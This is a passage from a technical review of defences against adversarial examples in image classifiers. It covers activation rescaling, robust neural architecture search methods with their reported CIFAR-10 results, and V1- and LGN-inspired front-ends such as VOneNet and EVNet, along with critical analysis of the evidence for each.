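Another recent proposal changes the size of the activation function's outputs rather than its curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module, A3, late in the network. A3 uses a learned mask to divide the channels into two groups, then computes a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for each group from the size of the activations. At test time, it shrinks the activations by these factors. During training, it also produces an amplified copy, and two extra loss terms train the network to perform better with the shrunken version than with the amplified one.

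With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, A3 raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%. Under AutoAttack the gain was much smaller, from 44.28% to 47.28%. The gap between the two accuracies grew from about 3 points to almost 10, which suggests that the module makes PGD less effective without improving the network's robustness by as much.

An ablation supports this reading. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained the network with A3 and then switched the module off for testing, accuracy fell to 48.87% under PGD. It fell less under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, to 46.72%. This preserved about 2.4 of the 3 points gained with A3, so most of that gain came from training, including the two extra loss terms, rather than from rescaling at test time.

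## The case for searching for robust architectures

Besides choosing an activation function, a network's designer has to decide which operations to use, in what order, and which layers feed which others. Researchers designed most standard networks, including ResNet, for accuracy on unaltered images, and the best structure for that may not be the best at resisting attack. Neural architecture search (NAS) leaves these choices to an algorithm, which searches a defined set of candidates for the one with the best score. If the score includes robustness, the search might find structures that nobody would have thought of.

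### Search space, search strategy and performance estimate

*A3D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of allowed networks, the search strategy determines which to try, and the performance estimate scores them.

Most robust searches look for a small building block, called a cell, and stack copies of it to make the network. A cell is a graph. Each node is a feature map, the grid of numbers that a layer produces, and each edge is an operation that turns one feature map into another. A node adds up what arrives along its edges:

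fⱼ = sum over i < j of oᵢⱼ(fᵢ).

A typical cell takes the outputs of the two previous cells as its inputs and has four nodes of its own. The first of these can receive two edges, the second three, the third four and the fourth five, which makes 14. There are usually eight options for an edge:

- no connection, or a skip connection that copies the input unchanged;
- max or average pooling, which replaces each small patch with its largest or average value;
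- a separable convolution, which filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels, in two sizes;
- a dilated convolution, which spreads the filter over a wider area by skipping pixels, also in two sizes.

If every edge can take any option, there are 8¹⁴ (about 4.4 trillion) possible cells. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and Jin, 2021) reports that PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about 80 hours. Robust search methods therefore differ mainly in how they avoid training every candidate.

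Differentiable architecture search (DARTS) avoids it by training all the options at once. Every edge computes a weighted mixture of the candidate operations, and the weights of the mixture, written α, become numbers that gradient descent can adjust. The search is an optimisation on two levels:

min over α of L_val(ŵ(α), α), where ŵ(α) = argmin over w of L_train(w, α).

The inner problem finds the network weights ŵ(α) that best fit the training images for a given α. The outer problem adjusts α to lower the loss on held-out validation images. Solving the inner problem completely before each change to α would take far too long, so DARTS replaces ŵ(α) with the current weights w after a single training step, w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), and alternates between the two levels. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest mixture weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. Selecting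 operations this way is a weak point, since the strongest operation in a good mixture won't necessarily work well alone.

### How a robustness term changes the choice

To search for robust architectures, researchers can add a penalty P to the validation loss L_val, making the outer objective L_val + γ·P. P is small for architectures that look robust, and γ sets the penalty's weight.

| Candidate | Validation loss | Penalty | Total at γ = 0.1 | Total at γ = 0.3 | Total at γ = 0.5 |
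|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Cell B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The search picks A when γ is below 0.3 and B when it is above. The designer has to choose γ, and the outcome also depends on whether P tracks the robustness of the finished network. P is usually a proxy that takes little compute, because measuring that robustness directly would require training every candidate.

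### RobNet: sampling from a shared supernet

Robust accuracy is the most direct estimate of an architecture's robustness. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) made it practical to measure for many architectures by adversarially training one large supernet that contains every candidate. They limited each edge to a separable convolution, a skip connection, both or neither, which leaves about 10⁸ possible cells. For each batch, they chose a candidate at random, ran 7-step PGD against it, and updated the weights it shares with the others. They then sampled 1,000 candidates, trained each for three more epochs, and measured its accuracy under PGD.

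Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.3%, but many candidates fell far below that. Because all the candidates had the same data and training procedure, this spread is good evidence for the premise of robust search, that architecture affects robustness. Some of the low scores may reflect the shared weights, though, because three epochs of training might not be enough for a good architecture to recover from poor supernet weights.

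Guo and colleagues compared the 300 most robust candidates with the 300 least robust. A linear classifier given only which operations were present separated the two groups with 98.7% accuracy. Nearly all its weights were positive, so cells with more connections tended to be more robust. The 98.7% figure overstates how well the classifier predicts robustness, because it was measured on the training data and leaves out the 400 candidates in the middle. Cells with more connections also tend to be larger, since they usually have more convolutions and more parameters. To account for size, Guo and colleagues sampled 100 cells at each of three size levels. In small and medium cells, robustness rose with the share of convolutions on edges between consecutive nodes. In large cells, the pattern was not obvious.

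They also let every cell in the network differ. For this they used another indicator, the flow of solution procedure matrix, which summarises how the features at one layer relate to those at another. They found that the distance between this matrix on clean images and on adversarial images was a good guide to robustness. The resulting networks, called RobNets, gained about 5 points of robust accuracy over widely used architectures, even with fewer parameters.

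### DSRNA and AdvRush: penalising slope and curvature

A differentiable search needs a robustness measure that it can follow downhill. Two such measures correspond to the first two terms in an approximation of the loss near an image:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient with respect to the image and H is the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can exploit a steep slope (large g) or a strong upward bend (large H).

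Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, targeted the slope, though they measured it on the network's outputs instead of its loss. The Jacobian J has one row for each class score, and each entry is the rate at which that score changes with one pixel. To first order, a perturbation δ changes score k by Jₖ·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits the size of this change:

|Jₖ·δ| ≤ ‖Jₖ‖_q · ε, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

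Here p is the norm used to measure the budget. For an L∞ budget, q is 1, so the limit is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This is the linear classifier's worst case, applied to a network treated as linear around one image. The search penalises the average of this limit over classes and validation images.

Hosseini and colleagues' other measure is a certified lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the label. For each operation in the cell, they find one linear function that is always below its output and another that is always above it. They scale both functions by the operation's mixture weight and pass them through the graph to bound the whole network. Unlike the Jacobian limit, this certified bound does not rely on a first-order approximation. But its gradients take a long time to compute in a large search space, so they developed the Jacobian version.

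Their claim that these measures give strong guarantees of obtaining a robust architecture is overstated. Both measures depend on the weights as well as the architecture, and training the network from scratch produces new weights. Rescaling the class scores also changes the Jacobian measure, although the validation loss in the objective discourages such rescaling.

AdvRush, which Mok and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalises the bend. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises its premise: whatever the training method, the smoothness of the input loss landscape reflects a network's intrinsic robustness. The penalty rests on an estimate of the largest eigenvalue of H, which Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, give as

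‖ (∇ℓ(x + h·z) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h ‖,

where z is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1. The formula compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the difference divided by h is H·z, whose length equals the largest eigenvalue when z points along the sharpest bend. This costs one extra gradient instead of the full matrix, which for a CIFAR image has more than nine million entries.

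A loss can rise steeply without curving, so penalizing curvature is not enough. The rest of the objective, or later adversarial training, must keep the slope small.

*HERCULES* (2026), a survey, describes further search objectives. RACL limits an approximation of the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. REASON scores candidate architectures with CLEVER, a robustness estimate that does not depend on any particular attack. WsrNAS optimizes for several perturbation budgets at once.

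### Separate cells for accuracy and robustness

Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, changed the search space as well as the objective. Their method, ARNAS, learns one cell for the first two-thirds of the network and another for the last third. It also replaces the fixed γ. At each step it computes the gradients of the clean loss and the adversarial loss with respect to the architecture, g₁ and g₂, and chooses the c between 0 and 1 that minimises

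‖c·g₁ + (1 − c)·g₂‖².

A small step against the combined vector lowers both losses, unless the vector is zero. For example, if the gradients are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2), the best c is 0.4. The combined vector is then (0.6, 1.2), and a step against it lowers the two losses equally fast. Fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give (2.2, 0.4), and a step against that vector would increase the adversarial loss, whose gradient is g₂.

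Ou and colleagues compared their network with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, all adversarially trained and attacked at 8/255 in L∞. DARTS and its variant P-DARTS searched for architectures based on clean accuracy alone. The operations column gives the computation needed to classify one image.

| Network | Parameters | Operations | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (hand-designed) | 11.2M | 38M | 84.09% | 45.86% | 43.22% |
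| DenseNet-121 (hand-designed) | 7.0M | 60M | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | 3.3M | 547M | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | 3.4M | 551M | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| DSRNA | 2.0M | 336M | 80.93% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| RobNet-free (cells differ) | 5.6M | 800M | 85.00% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| AdvRush | 4.2M | 669M | 85.59% | 52.76% | 49.28% |
| ARNAS | 4.5M | 1,270M | 85.92% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

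Every searched network beats ResNet-18 with at most half the parameters, and ARNAS beats it by 9.44 points under AutoAttack. But P-DARTS, whose search did not target robustness, comes within 0.1 points of RobNet-free and 0.8 of AdvRush, and is well ahead of DSRNA. Most of the advantage over ResNet-18 therefore seems to come from something other than the robustness objectives, perhaps the cell-based design or the way the comparison was set up.

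ARNAS has a clearer lead, but it uses nearly twice as much computation as AdvRush. Ou and colleagues acknowledge this and infer that computation affects robustness, and their ablation suggests how much. The second type of cell raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 51.82% to 52.36% with the usual channel widths, which double at both points where the network shrinks the image. Doubling the width only at the first point raised accuracy to 55.87%, and they attribute the extra computation to this change.

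The hand-designed baselines also look doubtful. The table lists 38 million operations for ResNet-18, but the version normally used on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 15 times as many. The usual ImageNet version takes about 1.8 billion on a 224 × 224 image, which scales down to about 37 million on a 32 × 32 one, close to the table's figure. Either the baseline was the ImageNet version, which shrinks a CIFAR image to 8 × 8 before its main blocks, or the count is wrong.

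Some searched networks also resist weak attacks much better than strong ones. ABanditNAS, another network that Ou and colleagues tested, kept 81.31% accuracy against one-step FGSM and 50.51% against 20-step PGD, but only 16.03% against AutoAttack. When they retrained ARNAS on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, it reached 50.00% under FGSM, compared with 27.82% for a hand-designed WideResNet. Under 20-step PGD, the WideResNet did better, with 24.83% to ARNAS's 21.49%. Only ARNAS's clean accuracy and its result against FGSM, a weak attack, therefore support their claim that the architecture transfers well to harder tasks.

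The structures may still be informative. Across 40 searched networks, the search tended to choose separable convolutions for the early cells and dilated ones for the late cells, which had no skip connections. Ou and colleagues suggest that dilated convolutions help because they have fewer learnable parameters, so the input has less influence on the output. They do have fewer in this search space, but mainly because the separable option applies its filters twice. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that robustness rises steadily with the number of convolutions.

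### Evolutionary search over several objectives

A weighted sum can miss good compromises. If the earlier example also included a hypothetical cell C with a validation loss of 0.48 and a penalty of 0.72, C would be more accurate than B and more robust than A, but no value of γ would give it the lowest total. Evolutionary searches can keep such candidates. They maintain a population of architectures, create new ones by combining and mutating existing ones, and keep those that are non-dominated, meaning no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

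Liu and Jin's method, MORAS, minimises clean error and error under attack. For each candidate it picks one of five attacks at random: FGSM, FGSM from a random start, PGD with or without a random start, or FGSM examples made against a different network. Because some attacks are stronger than others, it rescales the error by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of 18 hand-designed networks under the same attack:

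f₂ = (error under attack − μ) / σ.

The search covered 1,500 candidates, each trained for 15 epochs on 10,000 images. All five attacks use the sign of a gradient, so robustness to them may not extend to other kinds of attack.

After 200 epochs of fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the searched network had 58.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 48.43% for a version of ResNet-18 and 47.10% for a WideResNet-34. This ten-point gain is hard to trust. An iterative attack should do clearly better than a one-step attack, but 50-step PGD lowered the searched network's accuracy to 58.41%, only slightly below the 58.87% under FGSM from a random start. Accuracy under PGD also differed surprisingly between 66.18% without a random start and 58.56% with one, at the same nominal settings. The gradients may be misleading, or the attacks may not have run as described, and the tests did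 not include AutoAttack.

Liu and Jin's comparison of MORAS with a search for clean accuracy alone is more useful, because all the networks had the same 30-epoch training. The accuracy-only network reached 36.97% accuracy under PGD, and the four MORAS networks reached between 36.21% and 39.71%. The best MORAS network was therefore 2.7 points more accurate under attack than the accuracy-only network, and one of the four was slightly less accurate.

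Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, used a supernet to reduce the computation needed for the search. They scored each candidate on a fifth of the validation images under FGSM. They also trained a small model to predict the candidate's score on the full set and used the prediction as a third objective. Training the supernet took about two days, and they stopped the search after three days. One of the best networks reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 53.1% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 83.9% and 51.9% for ResNet-18. It had half ResNet-18's parameters but used about a third more computation.

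ResNet-18's 51.9% here is 6 points higher than in Ou and colleagues' table, under the same kind of attack at the same budget. The difference is larger than most gains researchers credit to search, and it leaves the searched network only 1.2 points ahead. A stronger training method can also close much of the remaining gap. In the 2026 study of maximum curvature, Yu and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU ResNet-18 to 51.37% under AutoAttack, only 1.3 points below ARNAS.

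A search can also aim to keep the network small. Liu and colleagues note that E2RNAS searched for accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. The search took less than one GPU day (one graphics processor running for a day), but the network it found had only 6% to 11% accuracy under PGD attack.

Evolutionary search remains active in 2026. *NERO-Net* (2026) argues that many searches use adversarial training, which makes it hard to isolate the architecture's contribution, and that many allow only cell-based designs. It evolves whole convolutional networks instead. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), NERO-Net scores candidates on both clean accuracy and accuracy after an attack, without adversarial training during the search. This makes the architecture's role easier to see, but the score can distinguish between normally trained candidates only when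 the attack is weak, and the ranking might change after adversarial training.

### Predicting robustness without training

Feng and colleagues go further and score a network before it has any training. Their zero-cost proxy uses only the random initial weights and a few images:

R = −exp(k·t) × ‖ (∇ℓ(x + h·z) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h ‖.

The first factor in the proxy, R, contains k, the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights for two images, averaged over layers and pairs of images. The second factor is the curvature estimate from AdvRush. R is always negative, and a value closer to zero predicts a more robust network, so the proxy favours low k and low curvature.

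The theory behind k concerns the neural tangent kernel Θ, a matrix of those dot products for every pair of images. In an infinitely wide network, Θ stays constant during training, and the training error after time t obeys

‖y − f_t(x)‖² ≤ exp(−λ·t) · ‖y − f₀(x)‖²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ. Feng and colleagues write the same bound for adversarial examples. The right-hand side then depends on the kernel of the adversarial examples and on the untrained network's error on them. Computing either would require an attack, so they substitute quantities that need only clean images.

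They use the largest eigenvalue of H to represent the initial adversarial error. This assumes that the loss gradient points along the direction of sharpest curvature. They cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which this alignment was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, with 1 being perfect. But they compute the proxy on untrained networks, where there is little reason to expect good alignment.

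The kernel substitution is harder to justify. Feng and colleagues found that λ for clean images correlates negatively with robust accuracy, so they replace the adversarial λ with the negative of the clean λ. To support this, they write the adversarial λ as minus the clean λ, plus a term involving the losses, plus a margin ξ. But they define ξ as whatever makes the two sides equal, and it can differ between architectures, so the equation does not establish a negative correlation.

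They also calculate λ as the average entry of the kernel, which is different from its smallest eigenvalue. A 2 × 2 identity matrix has an average entry of 0.5 and a smallest eigenvalue of 1, while a 2 × 2 matrix of ones has an average entry of 1 and a smallest eigenvalue of 0. The theory is better read as motivation for the formula than as proof that it works.

A proxy can still be useful if it ranks networks correctly. Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS space and compared their robust accuracy with the proxy's ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33. Ignoring ties, the proxy put about two in three pairs in the right order. An existing proxy based on the average kernel entry alone scored −0.29, so reversing its ranking would give 0.29. The curvature factor therefore appears to add only about 0.04.

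Their settings raise doubts about what that factor measures. With h at its default of 50, the formula moves every value in a CIFAR image by about 0.9, which is several times the usual budget of 8/255 even if the images are first standardised. The correlation stayed at 0.33 for every h from 0.5 to 5,000, so it does not seem to depend on how the loss behaves within that budget.

Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random cells and adversarially trained the best one. Scoring took 0.017 GPU days, or about 25 minutes. They list 0.4 GPU days for DSRNA and 0.7 for AdvRush, and estimate more than 3.3 for RobNet. The chosen network has 3.4 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, it reached 85.60% clean accuracy and 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The AutoAttack result is 6.75 points above ResNet-18 but only 1.45 above P-DARTS. ARNAS, from the same laboratory, does better at 52.66% but is missing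 from the comparison. The comparison also lacks a network drawn at random from the 1,000, which would have shown how much the proxy contributed.

The ResNet-18 figures match those of Ou and colleagues to two decimal places, although the two papers describe different training schedules. At least one paper must have reused published numbers, so the baseline and the searched network may not have had the same training. The searched network's result also varies between searches. When Feng and colleagues repeated the search twice, accuracy under 20-step PGD averaged 51.98%, compared with 52.75% in the main table, and clean accuracy averaged 82.90%.

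On CIFAR-100 the lead was larger. The network reached 29.95% under AutoAttack, compared with 18.02% for ResNet-18 and 24.07% for P-DARTS. On ImageNet, after 30 epochs of fast adversarial training, it reached 10.38%, compared with 7.91% for ResNet-18. Feng and colleagues also report a flaw in the proxy. Most of the 100 cells it scored highest had no skip connections, and networks without them are usually harder to train and less robust. The proxy is computed at initialisation, so it cannot detect problems that appear only in training.

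The proxy still saves a lot of search time. In a comparison within the DARTS space, a supernet took 6.3 GPU days to train and another 2.2 to search, and the resulting network had 50.79% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The network selected using the proxy reached 52.00%, with clean accuracy 0.67 points lower. Even a mediocre predictor may be worth using to save this much search time, though the final network still needs full adversarial training.

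*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another predictor that needs only initial weights. Its R-Score combines measures of a network's "linear activation capability" and the consistency of its features, and a selection step keeps candidates that are both robust and compact. The paper reports that the search takes 0.02 GPU days in a space of about 10²⁰ networks and that the result outperforms other robust search methods under white-box and black-box attacks. At the speed of Feng and colleagues' proxy, 0.02 GPU days is enough to score about 1,200 networks, so the size of the space is a poor guide to how much of it the search examined.

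## The case for modelling the early visual system

An automatic search can only combine operations that its designers have listed. The brain is another source of ideas. The small perturbations that fool a classifier rarely fool people, so a network that processes images more like people do might resist them too. Researchers have mostly copied the first few stages of vision, which neuroscientists understand best.

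However, people's resistance to perturbations designed for a network does not show that they would resist perturbations designed for them. An attacker computes a perturbation from a particular network's gradients, and nobody can compute gradients for a human brain.

### From the retina to V1

Light-sensitive cells in the retina turn an image into electrical signals. The retina's output cells respond much more to differences between a small spot and its surroundings than to overall brightness. Their signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. Many V1 cells respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and orientation in one small part of the visual field. Much of the detailed evidence comes from macaque monkeys, whose vision is similar to ours.

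### A correlation between V1 fit and robustness

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues asked whether networks that resemble V1 more closely are harder to fool. They compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings of 102 macaque V1 neurons, made while the animals viewed 450 images of textures and noise. For each network, they measured how much of the variance in the neurons' responses its internal activations could explain. They then attacked the networks with PGD at very small budgets. The L∞ budget was 1/1020, a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

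Across 30 networks, accuracy under attack correlated strongly with explained V1 variance (r = 0.85). Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94, so it did not arise just because some networks were better classifiers. Three of the networks had undergone adversarial training and scored highly on both measures. Without them the correlation fell to 0.73, so V1 fit accounted for about half the variation among the other 27. At attack budgets four times as large the correlation was 0.82, but this figure probably depends more on the three adversarially trained networks, because the others had little accuracy left to compare.

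A correlation across existing networks cannot show that making a network more like V1 would make it more robust. Dapello and colleagues therefore built a network with a model of V1 inside it.

### How VOneNet works

A VOneNet is a standard network with its first block replaced by the VOneBlock, a model of V1 with fixed weights. The other layers learn from ImageNet in the ordinary way, without adversarial training. The VOneBlock has three stages and outputs 512 channels, each a 56 × 56 grid. A small learned layer then reduces these to the number of channels that the rest of the network takes as input.

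The first stage applies a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp(−½(u²/σ₁² + v²/σ₂²)) · cos(2πf·u + φ),

where u = x·cos θ + y·sin θ and v = −x·sin θ + y·cos θ. The cosine draws the stripes and the exponential makes them fade. The angle θ sets their orientation, f sets how many fit into a degree of the visual field, φ shifts them sideways, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size and shape of the patch. Dapello and colleagues drew these values at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in V1. Each filter sees only one colour channel.

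They treated each image as spanning 8 degrees of the visual field, which gives a 224-pixel image 28 pixels per degree. The filters' preferred frequencies range from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree, the highest of which corresponds to stripes that repeat every five pixels. The filters should respond only weakly to an attacker's finest patterns, which can repeat every two pixels.

The second stage imitates two types of V1 cell. Half the channels are simple cells, which apply ReLU to the filter outputs. The other half are complex cells, which combine the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a striped pattern gives outputs of A·cos p and A·sin p, where p depends on the position of the stripes, the squares add up to A² for every p. A complex cell therefore detects the stripes but is insensitive to small shifts in their position.

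The third stage adds noise. A real neuron fires a different number of times when it sees the same image again, and in V1 the variance of this count is roughly equal to its mean. The VOneBlock imitates this by turning each response R into

R + √R · z,

where z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The noise stays on during both training and testing. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to an average of 0.324, the mean number of spikes that V1 neurons fire in 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is √R, so a longer time window, with more spikes, would have made the network less noisy. The choice of 25 milliseconds therefore affects the strength of the defence as well as its biological realism.

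The VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 recordings, which was more than any network with standard training did and within the range of the three adversarially trained networks.

### VOneNet against adversarial training

Dapello and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 version of VOneNet with two defences that change only the training: adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and training that combines adversarially chosen noise with images redrawn in different artistic styles. The attack column in the table averages six PGD attacks, with an L∞ budget of at most 1/255. To allow for VOneNet's noise, each PGD step followed the average of ten gradients. The corruption column covers 15 ordinary kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression.

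| Network | Under attack | Corrupted images | Mean of the two | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% | 62.4% |
| Noise and style training | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% | 74.1% |
| VOneNet | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 71.7% |

VOneNet's 18-point gain over ResNet-50 on the combined measure comes almost entirely from attacked images, where it gained 34.7 points, compared with 1.2 on corrupted images. Its 3.3-point lead over adversarial training comes from corrupted images, where adversarial training did worse than an undefended network. Under attack, adversarial training did slightly better than VOneNet. The combined score therefore supports VOneNet as a general defence, but not as a better defence than adversarial training against adversarial examples.

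VOneNet's practical advantages are clearer. It kept 9.3 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training and avoided the computation needed to generate attacks during training. The VOneBlock also improved robustness in two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S. These results are for small perturbation budgets, and VOneNet is much less robust than adversarially trained networks at larger ones.

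### How much depends on the noise

To find out which parts of the VOneBlock mattered, Dapello and colleagues changed or removed one part at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Under attack | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor values drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
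| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, VOneNet's accuracy under attack falls to about 20.5%, only 4 points above that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of the defence therefore depends on the noise, but the noise does not explain all of it. When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, the combined measure improved less than half as much as it did with VOneNet, where the noise follows the V1 filters.

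The noise might merely disrupt the attack without making the network more robust. Dapello and colleagues tested this by training a VOneNet with noise and then switching the noise off for both the attack and the final classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Training with noise therefore seems to have made the later layers rely on more stable features.

The ablations give less support to the idea that the robustness comes from resemblance to V1. Drawing the Gabor values from uniform distributions, instead of the ones measured in monkeys, made no clear difference to accuracy under attack. Dapello and colleagues also report that VOneNets with and without noise explain nearly the same amount of V1 variance, despite the 30.6-point difference in accuracy under attack. Explained V1 variance, the measure that inspired the design, therefore cannot account for most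 of its robustness.

### EVNets add the retina and the LGN

In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) extended the model to the stages before V1. Their Early Vision Networks (EVNets) pass the image through a fixed "SubcorticalBlock", then a slightly modified VOneBlock, then a standard network. The new block has two pathways, named after two types of LGN cell. The P pathway has three filters that compare colours, such as red with green, and the M pathway has one that ignores colour.

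Each pathway begins with light adaptation, which expresses every pixel relative to the image's average brightness x̄:

(x − x̄) / x̄.

A pixel of 0.6 in an image that averages 0.4 becomes (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.5. If the light dims by half, the pixel falls to 0.3 and the average to 0.2, so the result is still 0.5.

A difference-of-Gaussians filter then compares each spot with its surroundings by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one:

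w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − k·exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²).

Here r_c is the radius of the centre, r_s is the larger radius of the surround, and k sets the strength of the subtraction. In the P pathway, the tuned radii are about 1.5 and 7 pixels. The filter emphasises spots and edges, while its narrow Gaussian blurs variation between neighbouring pixels.

Contrast normalisation comes next. It divides each filter response D by a measure of the contrast nearby:

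D / (c + √(local average of D²))ⁿ.

The constants c and n determine how quickly the output levels off. With the values tuned for the M pathway (0.19 and 0.81), raising both the response and the local contrast from 0.2 to 1 only doubles the output.

Finally, Piper and colleagues split the noise between the SubcorticalBlock and the VOneBlock, because LGN responses vary less than V1 responses. They set the amounts so that the total variance at the end of the VOneBlock equalled the mean response, as in V1. They also used a 50-millisecond window with an average response of 0.655 spikes, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.81, compared with 0.57 in the original VOneNet.

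Piper and colleagues chose the block's settings to match six measured properties of LGN cells, not to improve robustness. The match was uneven. The centre radius of the block's P cells was 0.041 degrees, close to the measured 0.042, but the radius over which a stimulus excites them was 0.094 degrees, compared with a measured 0.236.

### What makes up the 9.3-point gain

The EVNet scored 9.3 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50 on a measure that averages accuracy under attack, on corrupted images and under domain shift, which is tested with cartoons, sketches and other unusual renderings of familiar objects. PRIME, also in the table, is a data augmentation method that trains a network on randomly transformed images.

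| Network | Under attack | Corrupted images | Domain shift | Combined score | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 26.8% | 75.4% |
| VOneNet | 26.1% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 34.5% | 72.9% |
| EVNet | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 31.3% | 32.5% | 39.5% | 34.4% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 36.5% | 76.0% |
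| EVNet with PRIME | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 72.0% |

The EVNet scored 20.0 points higher than ResNet-50 under attack, 2.8 higher on corrupted images and 4.8 higher under domain shift. VOneNet already had most of that improvement, and the subcortical stages added only 1.6 points to the combined score. The attack figures are lower than in the VOneNet comparison because they include larger perturbation budgets.

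Adversarial training beat the EVNet by 3.0 points under attack and 1.4 under domain shift. The EVNet's higher combined score came entirely from corrupted images, where it led by 9.4 points. PRIME alone, which leaves the architecture unchanged, also scored slightly higher than the EVNet. Combining PRIME with the front-end is still useful, because PRIME helps most with corrupted images and the front-end helps most under attack. The subcortical stages added little once PRIME was in use, as a VOneNet with PRIME scored 42.1%, only 0.6 points below the EVNet with PRIME.

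The front-end also made two smaller networks more robust, but their clean accuracy fell more than ResNet-50's did. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy under a reduced set of weak attacks rose from 20.9% to 45.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 68.1% to 61.4%. For CORnet-Z, accuracy under attack rose from 17.6% to 31.1% and clean accuracy fell from 53.2% to 44.7%. Piper and colleagues suggest that these networks adapt less easily to altered input than ResNet-50 does.

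### Ablations that separate robustness from resemblance

Piper and colleagues then removed parts of the EVNet and repeated the tests with the reduced set of weak attacks.

| Network | Under attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| Full EVNet | 53.8% | 70.5% |
| Without P cells | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Without M cells | 54.0% | 70.3% |
| Without light adaptation | 55.1% | 69.8% |
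| Without contrast normalisation | 53.5% | 70.7% |
| Without subcortical noise | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| Without the VOneBlock | 51.8% | 71.6% |

Noise is again important, because the EVNet's advantage under attack seems to depend on adding some of it before the VOneBlock. When Piper and colleagues removed the subcortical noise and increased the VOneBlock noise to keep the total the same, the network still had all the new filters, but its accuracy under attack fell below that of the simpler VOneNet. None of the variants was noise-free, so these results do not show how robust the filters would be on their own.

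Removing the VOneBlock from the network lowered accuracy under attack by only 2.0 points and improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Light adaptation slightly reduced robustness to attack, possibly because dividing by a dark image's low average brightness enlarges the perturbation along with the image.

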